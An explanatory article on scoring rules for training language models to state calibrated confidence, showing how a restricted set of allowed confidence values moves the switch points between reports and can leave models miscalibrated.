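# How restricting the allowed confidence values distorts training models to report calibrated uncertainty

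## How models are rewarded for stating honest confidence

Verbalized confidence is a language model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is right, as in "Canberra, 90% sure". A person who asks about a drug dose or a court case can use it to decide whether to act on the answer or check it first, and a program that uses the model's output can stop and ask for help when the confidence is low.

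Developers can train a model to state its confidence honestly by scoring each response with a reward that depends on the stated probability and on whether the answer was right. They choose the formula so that the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The mathematics assumes that the model may state any probability from 0 to 1, but in practice the choice is often narrower. Some prompts accept only whole numbers from 0 to 10, or a word such as "low" or "high". Some reward formulas do not distinguish between values close to 0, or between values close to 1. Models also tend to use the same few numbers whatever the prompt permits.

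### Stated numbers and checked answers

A stated number is only one sign of a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list two others, which are the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. A model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated ones are not, or the reverse, and most users see only the text. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

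Early work taught models to state confidence by example. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans finetuned GPT-3 to give an answer and a confidence on elementary mathematics problems. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question it had not seen in training. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues point out a drawback of teaching by example in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025). Nobody can observe the true chance that an answer is right, so the trainer has to construct a proxy for it, and the model's confidence can be no better than that proxy.

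To train a model to state honest confidence, reinforcement learning needs only a judgment of whether each answer is right. For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence c. A checker, usually a program that compares the answer with a reference solution, outputs z = 1 if the answer is right and z = 0 if it is wrong. A formula turns c and z into a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with a high reward more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model answers each question several times, and each response's reward is compared with the average for that question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) used 32 responses per question.

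The usual reward for training models to reason is z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore scores as much as a sound derivation, and a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward. Mehul Damani explains in MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

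A reward for stated confidence needs a target, which is the success probability p, the chance that the answer is right given everything the model has to go on. An answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, so p describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power, as Damani and colleagues note. A stated confidence is honest in this sense if it equals p.

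### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of them and gets 45 right. It states 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 25 right. The model is calibrated because each stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If it had stated 0.9 on all 100 questions, with the same 70 right answers, it would have been overconfident.

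A second model gives the same 100 answers and states 0.7 confidence for each. Seventy are right, so this model is also perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which gives the long-run frequency of rain for the place and season. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are seldom close to 0 or 1.

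Researchers therefore report two figures together. One is expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The best possible ECE is zero, although the result depends on how they draw the bins.

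AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bet that the right answer has the higher confidence, which is a coin flip at an AUROC of 0.5 and always wins at 1.

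Both models in the example have an ECE of zero. The first model's answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. For the second model, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. ECE does not capture this difference, which is why *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence stated before and after reasoning, reports both metrics.

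Even an AUROC of 0.74 is modest in practice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, close to the average in the literature. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also discards 52% of the correct ones. The share of correct answers lost falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

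### The Brier and log scores

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, either a loss to keep low or a reward to push up. The best-known one comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was concerned that forecasters adapted their forecasts to the system that graded them, which he called "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a grade that left them no reason to. In the form now usual for right-or-wrong outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

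(c − z)²

Lower scores are better. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by saying 0.3 each time, which scores 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice what the formula above gives.) An informative forecaster thus scores better than a merely calibrated one. Likewise, of the two models above, the one that states 0.9 and 0.5 has an average Brier score of 0.17, while the one that always states 0.7 has 0.21.

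The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the statement gave to what happened. For an answer stated with confidence c, it is ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the log score to a 1952 paper by Good. Many authors put a minus sign in front and minimise the score instead, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that both conventions are in use.

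Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that stating the success probability, and nothing else, gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes two lines of algebra. The answer is right with probability p, which costs (1 − c)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, which costs c². The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the stated confidence c. The first term is a square that is zero when c = p and positive otherwise. Stating p is therefore the single best choice, and any other value adds a penalty equal to the square of its distance from p.

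For the log score one needs a derivative. The expected score is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope in c is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c).

The slope is positive when c is below p, zero at c = p, and negative when c is above p, so the expected score is highest at c = p. If p is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two terms disappears, and the best confidence to state is still p.

The Brier score needs the squaring to reward honest confidence. If the loss were the plain distance between c and z, the expected loss would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in c, so it is lowest at c = 0 or c = 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right would minimize its expected loss by stating 1, so the loss would train it to exaggerate its confidence.

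The two proper scores agree on the best statement and disagree about the price of other ones. For an answer with a true chance of 0.7 the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The Brier score penalizes overstating confidence by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. At this value of p, the log score penalizes overstatement more than understatement, and its expected penalty is infinite for a claim of certainty that could be wrong.

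Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score as a reward to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on trivia questions. They held its answers fixed and trained only its stated confidence, so accuracy stayed at 63%. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

### The RLCR reward

Most developers want better answers and honest confidence from the same training run. The standard example of a reward for both is RLCR, "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", from Damani and colleagues. It is correctness minus the Brier score:

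R = z − (c − z)²

A right answer stated at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. At a stated confidence of 0.5 the two outcomes earn 0.75 and −0.25. The model gives up a little when it is right in order to lose much less when it is wrong, and whether that trade pays depends on p. Putting in the expected Brier score from above, the expected reward comes to

p² − (c − p)².

Stating p is again the best choice, and it earns p². Because p² grows with p, Damani and colleagues can also guarantee that the calibration term gives the model no incentive to choose a worse answer.

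*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from users' tolerance for error. Users differ in how much risk of error they will accept when acting on an answer. The paper defines a reward for each risk threshold and averages over all thresholds, treating each as equally likely. The result is correctness minus squared error. The squared error therefore reflects how well the stated confidence serves users across all levels of risk tolerance.

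Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. On HotpotQA test questions with both paragraphs in place, a model trained for correctness alone had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the model trained for correctness alone). On six other datasets, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other model. An ECE of 0.21 is still a large gap between stated and actual reliability, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

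### Where the allowed values run short

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write every reward of this family as a pair of functions of the stated confidence c, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Their main theory lets c take any value strictly between 0 and 1, but they note that in practice the prompt may ask for a value from a finite set, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100.

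Instructions are the most visible restriction on the confidence values a model can report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues told their model to choose among the numbers 0 to 10. Other prompts ask for words instead of numbers, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests both side by side.

Clipping happens inside the reward formula, so users of the model never see it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing the reward, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A stated 0 counts as 0.001 and a stated 10 as 0.999, so the model is restricted by both the 0-to-10 scale and the clipping. The researchers argue that clipping matters little if the cut-off is small enough.

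A model can limit itself to a few confidence values even when the prompt and the reward formula allow any value from 0 to 1. The RLCR prompt, for example, asks for "a number between 0 and 1 (inclusive)", with no grid and no clipping. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models are already strongly biased toward a few high values when this training starts, and the algorithm can reward only the values a model writes.

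The proof that stating p is optimal assumed none of these restrictions. It let c take any value from 0 to 1 and then set c equal to p, which is possible only if the model is allowed to state p. Gneiting and Raftery's definition of strictly proper includes the same requirement, since the forecasts a person may issue and the beliefs they may hold come from the same class. If the success probability is 0.73 and the model can only state confidence in tenths, it cannot state p exactly. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method that trains a model on a finite set of confidence tokens, therefore guarantees only that, under its version of the Brier score, the best choice is the token whose value is closest to p.

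## Which allowed value earns the most reward

ConfTuner's guarantee that the token closest to the success probability p earns the most reward on average depends on the Brier score. Other strictly proper scores can favour a value that is farther from p. Suppose a model may state only 0.9 or 0.99, and p is 0.95. Although 0.99 is closer, the model earns more on average under the log score by stating 0.9.

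### Switch points and reporting ranges

As before, f(c) is the reward for a right answer stated at confidence c, and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) = g(c) + p [f(c) − g(c)].

For each allowed value c, f(c) and g(c) are fixed, so the expected reward is a straight line in p, running from g(c) at p = 0 to f(c) at p = 1. The best value to state at a given p is the one whose line is highest there.

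Take two neighbouring allowed values a and b, with a the lower. Stating b instead of a gains f(b) − f(a) if the answer is right and loses g(a) − g(b) if it is wrong. The two values earn the same when

p [f(b) − f(a)] = (1 − p) [g(a) − g(b)],

and solving for p gives the switch point

s = [g(a) − g(b)] / [f(b) − f(a) + g(a) − g(b)].

Let a and b be neighbouring allowed values, with a lower than b, and let p be the probability that the answer is correct. The model earns more on average by stating a when p is below a switch point s, and by stating b when p is above it. The switch point equals the possible loss from stating b instead of a, divided by the sum of that loss and the possible gain. For example, if stating b could lose 4 points or gain 1 compared with stating a, b earns more only when p is above 4/5. The reporting range of an allowed value, where stating it earns the most, runs from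 its switch point with the neighbour below to its switch point with the neighbour above.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a bonus for right answers that is the same at every confidence does not change the switch points. RLCR adds such a bonus to the Brier score and therefore has the same switch points as the Brier score alone.

### The Brier and log scores compared

Written as a reward, the Brier score has f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Moving from a to b gains (b − a)(2 − a − b) if the answer is right and loses (b − a)(a + b) if it is wrong. The two add up to 2(b − a), so

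s = (a + b)/2.

The switch point is the midpoint, and the nearest allowed value always wins.

Under the log score, stating b instead of the lower value a gains ln(b/a) if the answer is right and loses ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] if it is wrong. For 0.5 and 0.9, the gain is 0.59 and the loss is 1.61, so the higher value earns more once the success probability exceeds about 0.73, compared with 0.70 under the Brier score. For 0.9 and 0.99, the gain is only 0.095 and the loss is 2.30, so the threshold is about 0.960, compared with 0.945 under the Brier score. The success probability of 0.95 in the opening example lies between these last two thresholds, so the log score favors 0.9 (an expected score of −0.215, against −0.240 for 0.99) and the Brier score slightly favors 0.99 (an expected loss of 0.0491, against 0.0500 for 0.9).

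Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that are strictly proper but treat overstatement and understatement differently. Their "Brier-log hybrid" has f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), and it penalizes overstatement more. Their "Overconfidence-1000" reward penalizes understatement more. The formula for s gives these switch points:

| Reward | Between 0.1 and 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 0.9 | Between 0.9 and 0.99 |
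|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, RLCR | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.945 |
| Log score | 0.268 | 0.732 | 0.960 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.319 | 0.751 | 0.961 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.249 | 0.681 | 0.944 |

When p is midway between two neighbouring allowed values, it is equally far from both. A reward that penalizes overstatement less than an equal understatement favours the higher value there, so the switch from the lower value to the higher one happens below the midpoint. Under the hybrid, it happens above the midpoint. The log score moves the switch point toward 0 in the lower half of the scale and toward 1 in the upper half, so the most extreme allowed values earn the most reward over a narrower range of p than under the Brier score.

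On a scale of tenths, the value that earns the most reward changes at nearly the same probabilities under the log score as under the Brier score, except at the ends. Under the log score, it changes from 0.8 to 0.9 when the probability of being correct passes 0.855, compared with 0.85 under the Brier score. But on the 0-to-10 scale of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, where a stated 10 counts as 0.999, the log score's change from 9 to 10 comes at 0.978. If 10 counted as 1, it would earn the most reward only when the answer was certain to be correct.

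### What holds for every proper reward

The midpoint rule fails for most proper rewards, but Tan and colleagues prove a weaker rule. The best allowed value is either the highest one that does not exceed p or the lowest one above p. If p is outside the range of allowed values, the nearest one is best.

The theorem assumes that the allowed values form a finite set strictly between 0 and 1, and that p also lies strictly between 0 and 1. The functions f and g must have continuous slopes, and as confidence rises, f must never fall and g must never rise. The theorem also assumes that stating p would be a best choice if the model could state any value.

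The proof looks at how the expected reward changes with c. Under these conditions its slope is (p − c) m(c), where

m(c) = f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c

is never negative. (Tan and colleagues use the same quantity with a minus sign and call it h.) The expected reward therefore rises, or at least does not fall, until c reaches p, and after that it does not rise again. Among the allowed values below p, none beats the highest. Among those above p, none beats the lowest. The argument never compares these two with each other, and which of them wins depends on the switch point.

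In this general form, the theorem allows ties. The plain correctness reward, with f = 1 and g = 0 at every confidence, meets all the conditions but gives the model no reason to state a value near p. Tan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring m(c) to be positive everywhere, so that only the two neighbours of p can earn the most reward.

The best allowed value therefore differs from p by at most the largest gap between neighbouring values, provided p lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Under the Brier score, it differs by at most half that gap. The difference can be larger under the log score. If only 0.5 and 0.9 are allowed, a model with p = 0.73 should state 0.5, which is off by 0.23, more than half the gap of 0.4.

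The lost reward is small when the allowed values are closely spaced. Stating c instead of p adds (c − p)² to the expected Brier penalty, so a model that states the nearest allowed value loses at most 0.05² = 0.0025 per answer with tenths and 0.000025 with whole percentages. If 0.5 and 0.9 are the only values, the loss reaches 0.04 at p = 0.7. The incentive to choose the nearer value can also be weak. At p = 0.73, stating 0.7 instead of 0.8 improves the expected Brier score by 0.004, but the reward for a single answer varies by far more than that depending on whether the answer is right.

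### Answer or abstain

The coarsest scale has two options. The model can answer, which signals that its confidence is above some threshold, or it can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests should state the threshold t in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected reward for answering is

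p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below, so t is the switch point. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 belongs to t = 2/3.)

Any fixed penalty for wrong answers implies a threshold in the same way. Several abstention methods use such a penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). One of them, TruthRL, subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model trained with it should answer whenever p is above 0.5.

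*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports a failed attempt to train one model to follow whatever threshold t the prompt states. Each training question came with a random t, stated in the prompt, and a penalty of t/(1 − t). The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where the penalty is zero. The paper attributes the failure to noise from mixing many thresholds.

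He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, the training algorithm. For each group of responses to a question, GRPO subtracts the average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that four of eight responses are wrong and four are "I don't know". Each wrong answer earns −9 at t = 0.9 and −0.11 at t = 0.1. After the division, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

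He et al. dropped the division. Large penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so they multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. The expected reward for answering becomes (1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹(p − t), which still changes sign at p = t. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, although 81% is below the 90% that a threshold of 0.9 requires. Both training methods had the same switch points in theory, so the difference came from how the algorithm handled the size of the rewards.

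### Building a scoring rule from bets

When the abstention reward is multiplied by 1 − t, a model that answers gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected gain is p − t.

Now suppose there is such a bet at every threshold between 0 and 1. A model that states confidence c takes all the bets with thresholds below c and declines the rest. If m(t) is the weight of the bets at threshold t, the totals are

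f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) m(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t m(t) dt.

A model that states p takes every bet worth taking and no others. If it states a higher value c, it also takes the bets with thresholds between p and c, which lose reward on average. If c is lower than p, it misses bets that would gain reward on average. Stating c instead of p reduces the expected reward by the sum of these losses or missed gains.

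With the constant weight m(t) = 2, the totals are f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². This is the RLCR reward, and the mistakes add up to (c − p)². The weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which grows toward both ends of the scale, gives the log score up to constants. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination* keeps that version finite by removing all bets with thresholds below a small number ε or above 1 − ε, which gives a clipped log score.

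Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a sum of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for a right or a wrong answer. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. If stating t is best when the true probability is t, the expected reward has zero slope there:

t f′(t) + (1 − t) g′(t) = 0.

Rearranging gives f′(t)/(1 − t) = −g′(t)/t. If we call this common value m(t) and integrate, we get back the two totals above. The rule is strictly proper if m puts some weight on every interval of thresholds. If an interval has no weight, all the stated confidence values inside it earn the same reward.

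A V-shaped rule, which has all its weight at one threshold v, depends only on whether the forecast is above or below v. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) builds other proper rules from V-shaped ones, with v restricted to a grid of values.

The weights can reflect the decisions people use the confidence for. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes someone with a 0.3 credence in rain. They may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet on the weather, and each decision has its own threshold. Levinstein argues that the right scoring rule for this person averages the losses over the decisions they expect to face. By this argument, if users mostly need to know whether an answer is at least 95% reliable, the scoring rule should put more weight near 0.95 than the Brier score does.

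### From many bets to a few

The bets also explain where the switch points fall. Moving from a to b means taking all the bets with thresholds between them. Together these gain ∫(1 − t) m(t) dt if the answer is right and lose ∫ t m(t) dt if it is wrong, with both integrals running from a to b. Putting them into the formula for the switch point gives

s = ∫ t m(t) dt / ∫ m(t) dt.

The switch point is the average threshold between a and b, weighted by m. For the Brier score, the weight is constant, so the average is the midpoint. The log score's weight is greatest near 0 and 1, which shifts the average toward whichever is nearer. The Brier-log hybrid's weight, 1/(1 − t), increases with t, so its switch points are always above the midpoint. Overconfidence-1000's weight decreases as t increases, so its switch points are always below the midpoint.

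Among rules with continuous weights, only the Brier score and rewards with the same constant weight, such as RLCR, make the nearest value win on every possible scale. If two allowed values move apart by equal steps, their midpoint stays fixed, but the average threshold stays at that midpoint only if the weights added at the two ends are equal. This must hold for every midpoint and every distance, so the weight has to be the same everywhere.

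A model that can state any probability decides on each bet separately, but one that can state only a or b must take either all the bets between those values or none of them. Those bets therefore act as a single bet with threshold s. With K allowed values, there are K − 1 such combined bets. For example, under the log score with allowed values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the two combined bets have thresholds of about 0.73 and 0.96.

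A model with these three values should state 0.9 both when p is 0.74 and when p is 0.95. Its expected reward is higher in the second case because more of those answers are right, but it gets no extra reward for distinguishing the two cases. A model that gave the same answers but could estimate only their average probability of being right would state 0.9 every time and get the same expected reward. Training with a coarse scale therefore gives no direct incentive to learn distinctions that fall between two switch points.

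### Certainty-based marking

In 1994, University College London (UCL) introduced a marking scheme with three confidence levels for its medical students. After each answer, the student chooses level 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks respectively, and a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6 (Gardner-Medwin, *Confidence-Based Marking*). UCL used the scheme in 17 medical exams (Gardner-Medwin, 2006, *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*), and the teaching platform Moodle offers it as "certainty-based marking".

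Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 mark or loses 2, so it pays when p is above 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 mark or loses 4, and pays above 4/5. The expected marks show the best level changing as p rises:

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

The scheme is ordinary marking plus two bets. Level 1 gives 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Level 2 adds a bet that gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, which is the abstention rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 2/3. Level 3 adds a further bet that gains 1 or loses 4, the same rule with t = 4/5. The student therefore judges whether p is above 2/3 and whether it is above 4/5.

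UCL used the scheme mainly for true-or-false questions, where p is at least 0.5 because a student who thought an answer less likely than that would choose the other one. The switch points divide the range from 0.5 to 1 fairly evenly. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin also tried penalties of 0, −1 and −4, which lower the switch points to 1/2 and 3/4.

A small change in the penalties can make some levels useless. Gardner-Medwin describes a scheme from elsewhere with the same marks for right answers but penalties of −1, −2 and −3. Each step up, including from a blank answer to level 1, then gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so all the switch points are at 1/2. A student should choose level 3 when the probability of being right is above 1/2 and leave the question blank when it is below. Levels 1 and 2 never do better than the better of those two choices.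 A student who honestly used the lower levels would score worse than one who always claimed to be sure.

Every level has a reporting range only if the switch points rise from one step to the next. They rise in a five-level scheme that Hassmen and Hunt devised in 1994, which gives 20, 54, 74, 94 and 100 marks for right answers and 10, −8, −32, −64 and −120 for wrong ones. The switch points are 0.35, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90, so the third level is best only between 0.55 and 0.62, while the fourth is best from 0.62 to 0.90. Students could hardly guess these ranges from the names of the levels, and Gardner-Medwin criticizes the scheme as hard to remember and understand.

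UCL students came close to the best strategy. Few of them had a share of right answers at any confidence level that fell outside that level's range. Their confidence levels also gave useful information about what they knew. In six exams, the random part of the variation in scores fell from 14.6% under ordinary marking to 8.1% when marking included the confidence levels.

### Choosing the reporting ranges first

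A designer can also choose the switch points first, by deciding which success probabilities should lead to which statement, and then look for a reward that makes this the best policy. Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when such a reward exists for multiple-choice questions in general. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) extends their result to private information other than probabilities.

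The sets of beliefs assigned to the different statements must form a power diagram. To draw one, the designer places a point for each statement in the space of possible beliefs and gives each point a weight. A belief belongs to the statement for which the squared distance from the belief to the point, minus the point's weight, is smallest. If the weights are equal, this is the statement with the nearest point. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017) explain in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* that the condition arises because each statement's expected reward is linear in the belief, which makes the boundary between any two statements flat.

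With three possible outcomes, such as sun, rain and snow, this condition excludes even some divisions whose boundaries are all straight. When an answer is either right or wrong, the belief is a single number p, and the condition requires only that each statement cover one interval of p.

A designer could not reward a model for saying "extreme" when p is below 0.1 or above 0.9 and "moderate" otherwise. The difference between the two words' expected rewards is linear in p, so if "extreme" earns more at both ends, it also earns more everywhere in between.

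A developer can divide the range from 0 to 1 into any set of intervals by adding one bet at each boundary. Suppose the developer wants "low" below 0.5, "medium" from 0.5 to 0.9 and "high" above 0.9. "Low" can earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Medium" adds a bet at 0.5 that wins or loses 1, so it earns 2 or −1. "High" adds a second bet, at 0.9, that wins 1 or loses 9, so it earns 3 or −10. If −10 is too harsh for stable training, the second bet can win 0.1 or lose 0.9 instead, which keeps the boundary at 0.9 but makes "high" earn 2.1 or −1.9.

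At a switch point, the two neighbouring values always earn the same reward. Frongillo and Kash give rounding down as an example of a rule that no reward can enforce exactly, because the reward would have to break these ties. This hardly matters for training, since p rarely falls exactly on a switch point.

The reward depends only on the pair of payments attached to each statement, not on the words "low", "medium" and "high", so a developer can choose the switch points and the labels separately. When the payments come from a scoring formula, the numbers put into the formula fix the switch points, but the model can write different numbers. Frongillo and Kash show that restricting a scoring rule to a few values always produces a valid power diagram. Under the Brier score, each p belongs to the nearest value in the formula. Under other rules, it belongs to the value with the smallest expected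 loss.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models wrote a whole number n from 0 to 100, which the reward treated as (n + 0.5)/101. This keeps every value strictly between 0 and 1, as their theorem requires. It also makes all the reporting ranges equally wide under the Brier score, since n earns the most expected reward when the success probability p is between n/101 and (n + 1)/101. If the reward used n/100 instead, the ranges for 0 and 100 would be half as wide as the others. Writing 100 would then earn the most expected reward only when p was above 0.995, instead of above 0.990.

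A developer could give the label "0.9" a reporting range from 0.6 to 0.8. The model would then maximize its reward by writing 0.9 for answers that are right about 70% of the time, and users who took the number literally would trust those answers too much. A milder mismatch can occur under the ordinary Brier score, because the success probabilities within a reporting range may not average to the label.

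## Why the best allowed value can still be miscalibrated

A model that always states the allowed value with the highest expected reward gives the same number to every answer in that value's reporting range. The share of these answers that are right is the average of their success probabilities:

accuracy at c = average of p over the reporting range of c.

An allowed value c is calibrated only if it equals the average success probability of the answers reported at c. Nothing in the reward makes the two equal, because the developer picks the allowed values, while the questions and the model's ability determine the average. For example, if the allowed values are tenths and the reward is the Brier score, the model's best report is 0.9 whenever its success probability is between 0.85 and 0.95. If most answers in that range have a success probability near 0.86, about 86% of them are right. The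 model is then overconfident by about four percentage points at 0.9, even though 0.9 was the best allowed value for each of those answers.

On a scale of tenths under the Brier score, a value with neighbours on both sides is the best report only for probabilities within 5 points of it, so the average of those probabilities is also within 5 points. But the highest and lowest allowed values are also the best reports for all probabilities beyond them, so on a scale that stops at 0.7, the top value can be off by as much as 30 points.

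### Two kinds of question and three allowed values

Suppose that half of a model's questions have a success probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, and that the model may state only 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99. The value 0.01 is never the best choice here. The other two have these expected scores:

| Success probability | Brier, stating 0.5 | Brier, stating 0.99 | Log, stating 0.5 | Log, stating 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
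| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.392 | −0.69 | −1.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.196 | −0.69 | −0.93 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so a model trained with the Brier score states 0.5 on the harder half of the questions, where it gets 60% right, and 0.99 on the easier half, where it gets 80% right. It is therefore 10 points underconfident on the harder half and 19 points overconfident on the easier half, for an ECE of 0.145. The two errors partly cancel in the averages. Mean confidence is 0.745 and accuracy is 0.70, so a developer who compared only these two figures would see a gap of 4.5 points.

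Under the log score, 0.5 is the best allowed value for both kinds of question, because 0.99 scores better than 0.5 only when the chance of being right is above about 0.85. The model therefore states 0.5 every time but gets 70% of the questions right, so it is underconfident by 20 percentage points. Because it gives the same confidence on easier and harder questions, its AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.62 for the model trained with the Brier score.

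In any group of these questions, between 60% and 80% of the answers are right, but none of the allowed values lies in that range. Every way of assigning those values to the questions is therefore miscalibrated, and better training could not fix either model.

### An evenly spaced scale

Suppose the success probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the allowed values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The switch points under the Brier score are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The reporting range of 0.75 runs from 0.625 to 0.875 and averages 0.75, so this value is calibrated, as are 0.25 and 0.5. The reporting range of 1 runs only from 0.875 to 1 and averages 0.9375, so 6.25% of the answers given a confidence of 1 are wrong. Likewise, 6.25% of the answers given a confidence of 0 are right. Each end value covers an eighth of the answers, so the ECE is about 0.016.

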